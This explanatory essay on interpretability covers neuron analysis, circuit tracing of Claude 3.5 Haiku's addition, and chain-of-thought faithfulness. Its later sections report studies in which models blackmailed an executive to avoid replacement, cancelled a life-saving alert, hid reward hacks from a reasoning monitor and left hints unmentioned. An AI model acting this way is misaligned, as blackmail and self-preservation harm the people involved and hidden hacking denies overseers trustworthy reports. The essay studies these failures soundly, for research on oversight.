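The transistors do simple things, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happened to need while it was starting and another did not. Each is a cause of the game's starting, since the game would not have started without it, but we learn almost nothing from that about what the transistor does. A neuroscientist who got this result from an animal might conclude that she had found the brain cells for playing Donkey Kong, a reading that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

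Jonas and Kording also drew tuning curves, which show how a cell's activity varies with some feature of what an animal sees. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the chip had most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly related to it. Their activity probably varied with brightness because the chip did different work at different stages of the game, and the screen happened to be lighter at some stages than at others.

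Other standard methods gave a mixture of true, false and unhelpful results.

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store digital states and some that invert signals | It has only one physical type of transistor |
| Averaging activity over an area, roughly as fMRI does | Rhythms that differ between areas and look like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
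| Testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers influence the accumulator, another store for numbers, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | The influence runs both ways |
| Reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components | Some components follow the chip's clock, and one follows the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes instructions |

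This happened because Jonas and Kording lacked a way to get from the data to the right description. The instruments cannot be to blame, because the data were complete, and the chip was not too complex for people to understand, since engineers do so at every level. Jonas and Kording point out that if someone could guess the right structure, it would be reasonably easy to test.

### Is the chip a fair test?

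Jonas and Kording acknowledge the obvious objection that a brain is not a processor, and they list many of the differences. Neurons are analogue, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. A brain does far more things in parallel, and its healthy regions can take over from damaged ones. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Jonas and Kording therefore advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other.

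But most of these differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has one kind of transistor and behaves exactly the same way every time, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. If a method fails on the chip, anyone who trusts it on a brain needs to explain why it should work better there.

A better objection is to the choice of behaviours. Starting a video game involves a large part of the chip, so we should expect to learn little about a transistor's job by removing it. Jonas and Kording accept that the removals could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They add that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of a brain. This is less of a problem with a language model, because a researcher can give it only short sums for as long as she likes.

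The study also does not weaken the evidence about the Virginia teacher. His doctors were trying to find out whether the tumour affected his behaviour, and they did not need to know how his cortex processed information to do that.

### Why one neuron seemed to do unrelated jobs

A company that owns a language model has data as complete as Jonas and Kording's, but it has no engineer's diagram to check its results against. Training determined the model's weights, and nobody chose what each part would do.

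Single neurons are a natural place to start. Researchers mostly study the ones in blocks called MLPs, which appear in every layer. If x is the model's list of numbers for a token, one neuron changes it to

x + aw

where a is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text, and w is a list of numbers that stays the same after training. The activation determines when and how strongly the neuron acts, and w determines what it adds.

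Researchers found that many individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons.

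An invented network with two neurons and three concepts shows how this could work. Let the pattern for "cat" be (0.87, 0.5), meaning that a cat gives the first neuron an activation of 0.87 and the second an activation of 0.5. Let "car" be (−0.87, 0.5) and "violin" be (0, −1). If an image contains several of these things, their patterns add up. To find out whether a cat is present, a later part of the network calculates

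cat score = 0.87 × (activation of neuron 1) + 0.5 × (activation of neuron 2)

and it does the same for the other concepts with their own patterns.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat score | Car score | Violin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Violin | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
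| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network ignores negative scores, it can distinguish the three concepts with only two neurons. However, the patterns interfere with one another when concepts occur together. A cat and a car together each get half their proper score, and when all three things are present, the patterns cancel out and every score is zero. The method therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves room for a huge number of patterns that barely interfere with one another.

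Neuron 2 is equally active for cats and cars, although they have nothing in common in this example. The network could just as well have paired cats with violins. If real neurons are like this, studying them one by one is nearly hopeless, and researchers have to separate the concepts first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They then study an approximation of the network, and Hu and colleagues note that its individual features can change when someone trains a new autoencoder.

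### The cat-and-car neuron reread

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found connections in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature into unrelated dog neurons, and this became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing the car there.

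He also has a new explanation for the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron detects a single feature and should also respond to similar V shapes on other objects. Superposition gives no reason to expect that response.

Cammarata's experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than either example. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% were after he changed the architecture but kept the training data and network size the same. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This is evidence against the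 idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts.

Language models had looked even less promising. Cammarata recalls a 2023 study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative, which he counts separately.

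Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures by how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think these functions were unrelated. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) raise a similar possibility in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. A neuron that seems to combine two concepts because it is active for both "lender" and "riverside" may just be responding to the word "bank".

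Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audits preliminary. He warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. His tools also make mistakes. One missed that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", because it analysed only earlier text. Hu and colleagues argue that every claim about a mechanism depends on how someone measured it. For example, the result of swapping activations between two runs of a network can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input, and 70 teams reached conflicting conclusions from the same brain scans.

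### Objections and further tests

The essay drew much attention and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, which made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

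Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose jobs someone can describe, while Hilton is talking about how much of the model's working anyone understands. The two can differ widely, as they do for the chip. Every one of its transistors has a clear job as a switch, but Jonas and Kording still could not get from the switches to the registers and the adder.

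Potts's complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in October. On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse (only a few matter at a time), easy to describe briefly and predictable. They tested sparsity on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks, or "experts". When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

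That figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs on every token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For a single token, the largest model needs roughly 80 times as many neurons as the 6507 chip has parts.

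This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain an output by listing the neurons involved, even if each one is readable. It may overstate the difficulty, since many of those neurons probably do routine work that has little to do with the question someone is asking. But loss could rise only slightly on average while one answer changes a lot. The group has not yet tested the 90% estimate, though it says it will.

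Another line of work studies what neurons add (w in the formula above) as well as what makes them active (a). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

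Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They worked in a programme run by Anthropic, so their finding gives Cammarata some support from outside his own company. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. In this respect a language model is quite unlike the chip, where any one of 1,560 transistors could stop everything. Still, the neurons involved in a fact mostly represented concepts related to it.

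Some features that researchers learned with a second network also correspond to single neurons in the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found many such matches for transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate an MLP block. For the matched features, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature would be active with a median AUC of at least 0.977. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, so the second network may offer less of an advantage than researchers had assumed.

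The evidence for treating neurons as the unit of explanation is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an older image network, with the combinations of neurons that capture most of the variation in its activity. The combinations gave a more complete account of the network, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could answer that this reflects AlexNet's old architecture, since he blames architectural problems for the mess in InceptionV1. The result is still a reason not to assume that neurons are the right unit in every network.

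Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers for each token that the neurons read from and add to. She argues that the need for compression is much greater there, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers can read neurons directly, but the information passing between layers is still tangled.

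 testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire pieces, expects at least some of the techniques to carry over, but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they work on models with unpublished architectures.

### From seeing a part to knowing the mechanism

Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that usually relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes instead. A researcher might find that this neuron is active whenever a model correctly answers that Denver is in Colorado. Hu and colleagues describe several steps between such an observation and knowledge of the mechanism, with examples from both brains and networks.

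She first has to ask whether a single neuron is the right thing to study. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read details of a task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to those details. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. The Colorado neuron might therefore be the most readable part of a larger pattern that would work almost as well without it.

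She also has to distinguish information present in the model from information the model uses. Language models can encode grammatical properties they do not need for the task they learned, much as the human visual system carries category signals that do not predict how people sort objects. To show that the model uses the Colorado signal, she would have to remove or change it and see whether later activations and the answer change as expected.

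A model can also contain information that doesn't show up in its behaviour. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and may judge the result by whether it still answers questions on the subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models after cybersecurity unlearning. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who saw only the model's answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

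If switching off the Colorado neuron does change the answer, the neuron matters, but it might either supply the name of the state or help the model recognise that the question is about geography. The songbirds that recovered their song after permanent brain damage, and the networks whose later components make up for a missing one, show that a single intervention can mislead. Hu and colleagues recommend working out what each account predicts. If the neuron supplies the name, switching it off should make "Colorado" less likely and have little effect on answers about Utah. If it helps recognise geography questions, switching it off should make answers about both states worse.

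The last step is to find out how the parts work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has prepared, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex stay active. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the wait was over. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by studying either side alone. In language models, components called attention heads move information between tokens, and researchers have found a group of them that work together to identify the indirect object of a clause. Engineers can explain how all the parts of the 6507 work together, but researchers can do this for language models only on particular tasks.

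## How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, work together to add 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, 95, it described the method that schools teach, which was not the method they had found inside it.

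### How circuit tracing works

Circuit tracing explains one output at a time. The researchers trained a second network, a type of transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. They then built a substitute model for the prompt they wanted to study, replacing the neurons with these features and copying the original model's attention patterns. They put anything the features failed to reproduce into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output, dropped the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

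The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

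This is much more informative than removing transistors from the chip, because the graph predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main paths working in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer and the other worked out its last digit.

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads from the prompt** | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
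| **Concludes** | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The two paths together determine the answer, though neither is enough by itself. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, only one of them can be the answer. Here, 95 is 3 away from the estimate and 85 is 7 away. Each path makes the answers that fit it more likely, and 95 fits both. The model does not seem to compare these distances as a separate step.

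The middle of the last-digit path works like a memorised table, with a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose a feature received both numbers directly, so that its total for a + b was g(a) + h(b), where g and h are the contributions of the first and second number. Then

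[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

because both sides contain the same four terms. The brackets on the left are the feature's totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. If the feature is active for both, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. But those are the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. A feature therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step without also being active for some wrong sums. The model first has to recognise particular combinations of inputs.

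Researchers at Anthropic tested the two paths by suppressing parts of each. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the estimate weakened but the last-digit path was unaffected. The paths are therefore largely separate in the original model, as they are in the substitute.

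The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain only one of them. The 98 fits, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing the final 9 should then have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

The model also used the memorised table in text that contains no sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume is from 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the label describes the feature correctly, since nobody had chosen the label with citations in mind.

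### Haiku's own account

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it poorly describes how Haiku produced it. The school method starts with the ones because the tens column needs the carried digit. Haiku estimated the sum's size without first working out the last digit, and the estimate remained largely intact when researchers suppressed the last-digit path. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku produced 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features as before.

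The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were correct. That process did not require the model to use the school method or to keep a record of the method it did use.

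Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or thinking. It is unclear whether "sincere" applies to a language model, but the traces contain no evidence that Haiku identified its real method and hid it.

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That estimate is their own judgement, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method copies attention from the original model, so it cannot explain why information moved from one token to another. It is also hard to use the method to explain why something did not happen. One trick prompt got Haiku to begin explaining how to make a bomb, and the graph did not show why the features that produce refusals did not become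 active sooner.

By 2026 researchers had a possible way round one of these problems. Arora and colleagues found that single neurons are as good a unit as learned features. If that is right, researchers can trace circuits through the original model instead of an imperfect substitute. But a complete trace of a large model would still be far too big to read. The best available success rate remains a quarter, for one method and one small model, and no comparable figure seems to exist for the newest models.

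### What people say about their own choices

People also give false accounts of their thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say why. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

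Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why anyone would behave that way. Observers with no access to the person's thoughts tend to give the same explanations. Haiku's account of carrying the one fits this description well, because an observer would have guessed the same thing.

But the stockings experiment does not show that every shopper was wrong about why she chose her pair. Suppose a woman examined the pairs from left to right and switched to each new pair because it seemed slightly softer. Position would then be a cause of her choice, but softness could still have been her reason, even if she imagined the difference.

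Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a more direct test in 2005. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the person to explain the choice. On three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

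Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. Including people who later said they had suspected something, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%. Most participants explained a choice they had not made, and their explanations were about as confident, detailed and emotional as those for their real choices. One praised the woman's earrings, although the face he had picked had none. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

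If someone explains a choice they never made, the explanation cannot be an accurate report of how they made it. People's explanations of their real choices may still be true, but if the two kinds look the same, a listener cannot use confidence or detail to tell which ones to believe.

Some of the clearest examples of confabulation come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, one such patient saw a chicken's claw on the right of a screen and a snowy scene on the left. The claw reached only his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and the snow reached only his right. When he pointed to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. Although his left hemisphere had not received the image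 of the snow, when asked to explain his choices he said at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

But people are often right about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that we usually know what we are perceiving, feeling and paying attention to, and that our explanations are often correct when the real influence is obvious and plausible. Someone who refuses to carry a suitcase past eight guards and says the guards put her off is almost certainly right. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports are most reliable when people think aloud during a task, because they are describing information they are using then. Careful questioning also helps. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the choice-blindness experiment in 2013 and guided some participants through a description of their choice, those participants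 detected 80% of the swaps.

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says they carried the one is usually right too, and the small 1 written above the tens column shows it.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now produce something like that sheet of paper. Before answering, they write out a line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and this text feeds into the computation of what comes next. The reasoning is therefore more likely to be accurate than Haiku's explanation, which came after the answer. How well it reflects what produced the answer is called its faithfulness.

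Lindsey and colleagues used tracing to tell faithful from unfaithful reasoning in three cases. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did calculate the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

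In the third case, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written reasoning changed to reach the new answer. In the square root case, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The graph did not show why the model used the hint.

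Researchers can also test faithfulness without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Nobody could make such a comparison for Shane Tamura, with only one thing changed and everything else the same.

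Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good scores, in settings where exploiting a hint could earn them. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

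*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, in 41,832 runs. The share of answer-changing hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted this share better than the model's size did. The share also depended on the kind of hint. When a user's suggested answer changed a model's own, the model acknowledged the suggestion 53.9% of the time on average.

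These percentages are less exact than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ten-point difference between two models may therefore mean very little if different teams tested them.

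In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers. Many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so those users will miss most of the mentions. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, since a model can mention a hint without attributing its answer to it.

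Baker and colleagues, whose work Young discusses, argue that a chain of thought can help people notice dangerous behaviour without exactly matching the model's computation. An auditor can similarly learn a lot from a company's emails even if they don't record every motive. But readers can't tell from the text alone when an influence has gone unmentioned, so a clean chain of thought is much weaker evidence of good behaviour than an incriminating one is of bad behaviour.

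### Can models detect their own internal states?

Haiku's mistake might mean that language models have no access to their own workings, or only that this model had never learned to use that access. To find out, researchers need to know what is happening inside a model when they question it. Lindsey (2025) arranged this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by steering a model towards a chosen concept and then asking it about its internal state. If the model names the right concept before the concept has affected anything it has written, it cannot have inferred the answer from its own text.

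Lindsey concluded that models have at least a limited ability to report on their internal states in some circumstances. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this, succeeded in roughly a fifth of trials. Lindsey also warned that injecting a concept puts a model in a situation unlike any in its training or normal use.

The result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and score the reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model about the injections, asks "Do you detect an injected thought?", and scores noticing an injection separately from identifying the concept. When *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked a plain question of this kind, the probability of a "Yes" rose only from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. The paper still concludes that models can detect earlier injections, so a model may answer "no" even when its activations contain information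 about the injection.

Models also detect a change more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on large open models. The models often detected that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably name the concept. They then tended to guess something common and concrete, such as "apple", and the wrong guesses came sooner than the right ones. The model has a little real information about itself and fills the gap with a plausible answer, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson described.

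None of this makes Haiku's account of how it adds any more accurate. A model that can detect a large artificial change in its activations may still be unable to describe the computation it normally uses to add numbers.

### Google's accidental penalty

A developer may be tempted to train a model until its written reasoning stops mentioning misconduct. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any released model, and described the result in October 2026. Google penalized the model for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

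According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Google measured open discussion by the frequency of words related to hacking. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

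A rough calculation shows what this means for someone monitoring the model. It starts from 100 hacks and assumes that hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| **All hacks** | 100 | 126 |
| **Mentioned in the reasoning** | 89 | 80 |
| **Not mentioned** | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, silent hacks quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. That fall is too small to explain most of the 61% drop in hacking-related words. The model may also have used fewer such words each time it mentioned a hack, or used them less often when it was not hacking. Anyone who judged the training by those words would have thought the model's behaviour had improved a lot when it had got worse.

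The incentives explain why. Suppose a hack scores 1, an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, and mentioning a hack subtracts 0.5. An open hack then scores 0.5, honest work 0.6 and a silent hack 1. These numbers are invented, but only the order of the results matters. The penalty makes honest work score higher than open hacking, yet training will still favour the silent hack. Ruth's manager would get a similar result if he docked her wages whenever she confessed to taking money but never checked the till.

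To correct the behaviour, a developer has to stop rewarding hacking, for example by closing the loophole or detecting the hack in the finished work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The reasoning is useful for detecting hacks only as long as the model has no incentive to keep them out of it.

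A model's explanation can also improve while its behaviour stays the same. A developer could presumably train Haiku to say that it estimated the size of the sum and looked up the last digit. That would make its explanation of 36 + 59 more accurate without changing how it adds. But Haiku might only be reciting the new explanation, and might give it even for sums that it solves in some other way.

### Checking an account against the inside

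Psychologists detected confabulation by designing experiments in which they already knew the truth. Johansson and Hall knew which face each participant had chosen because they had swapped the photographs, and Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew why the left hand pointed at a shovel because they had controlled what each hemisphere saw. Nobody has that control outside the laboratory. Neither Tamura's brain tissue nor any scan could have shown which of his two notes described his actual motive.

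Haiku's claim that it had carried the one was equally plausible, but researchers could compare it with the features that produced the 95, suppress some of those features and watch the answer change. This check requires the model's weights, and in 2025 it worked on about a quarter of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also began their study of unfaithful reasoning with a good idea of what they would find, and an auditor looking for a hidden motive that nobody suspects would have a harder job. Still, researchers can sometimes test a model's account of itself against the computation it describes, whereas they usually have to judge a person's account by whether it fits what else they know about that person.

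## A language model that chose blackmail in a test

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether AI models would act against the companies using them. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, the researchers tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could read email and act on their own. Some of their actions would be crimes if a person did them.

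In the best-known scenario, a model working at a fictional company reads emails showing that an executive named Kyle is about to replace it with another AI system and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the replacement, argue against it openly, or threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic had tried an earlier version, in which an engineer was having the affair, on Claude Opus 4. In a blog post also called *Agentic Misalignment*, Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that the model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer".

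La Salle Falconer's *We Taught AI To Win at All Costs* (2025) gives the rates for five of the models.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 79% |

Models in the study also lied, evaded safeguards and tried to steal corporate secrets, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

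None of these figures describes a current model. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in late 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. Newer models do misbehave in other simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from six companies and found cases of models secretly changing code, helping a user conceal fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information. They were searching for failures, so their results do not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

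### What the models wrote

The most direct evidence about why a model chose blackmail is the reasoning it wrote beforehand. GPT-4.5 wrote of the "explicit imminent threat of termination to my existence". In a more extreme scenario, the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* quotes a model that called cancelling the alert "a clear strategic necessity". Its stated reasons were to secure its own position and to continue "American-focused AI guidance".

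A model's written reasoning is not always faithful, as the experiments with hints showed, so these statements may not explain the blackmail even though they look like confessions with a motive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore tested whether sentences about survival affected the blackmail. They collected 20 lines of reasoning that had ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models with public weights. They then cut the reasoning off just before a particular sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. If the sentence mattered, continuations without it should end differently.

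A model may express the same idea again a few lines later, so the researchers repeated the procedure until the idea stopped reappearing. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts.

To measure a sentence's effect, Macar and colleagues sorted the endings into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence

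D = P<sub>1</sub> ln(P<sub>1</sub>/Q<sub>1</sub>) + P<sub>2</sub> ln(P<sub>2</sub>/Q<sub>2</sub>) + … + P<sub>6</sub> ln(P<sub>6</sub>/Q<sub>6</sub>)

where P<sub>k</sub> is the share of runs that end in category k without the idea, and Q<sub>k</sub> is the share with it. D is zero if removing the idea changes nothing. For sentences about self-preservation it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most √(D/2), and √(0.003/2) is about 0.039. On average, then, removing these sentences changed the blackmail rate by less than four percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had larger effects.

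Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations than causes. That is a reasonable conclusion about the statements, but the threat of replacement may still have had an effect. The emails about the replacement stayed in the prompt on every run, and they could have led the model to form its plan even if it wrote nothing about survival.

A model's written reasoning can also help cause its behaviour, even when it is an unreliable account of the model's motives. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences they had written themselves had little effect, but sentences the model had produced from the same starting point were much more effective, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether.

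### Changing the facts of the case

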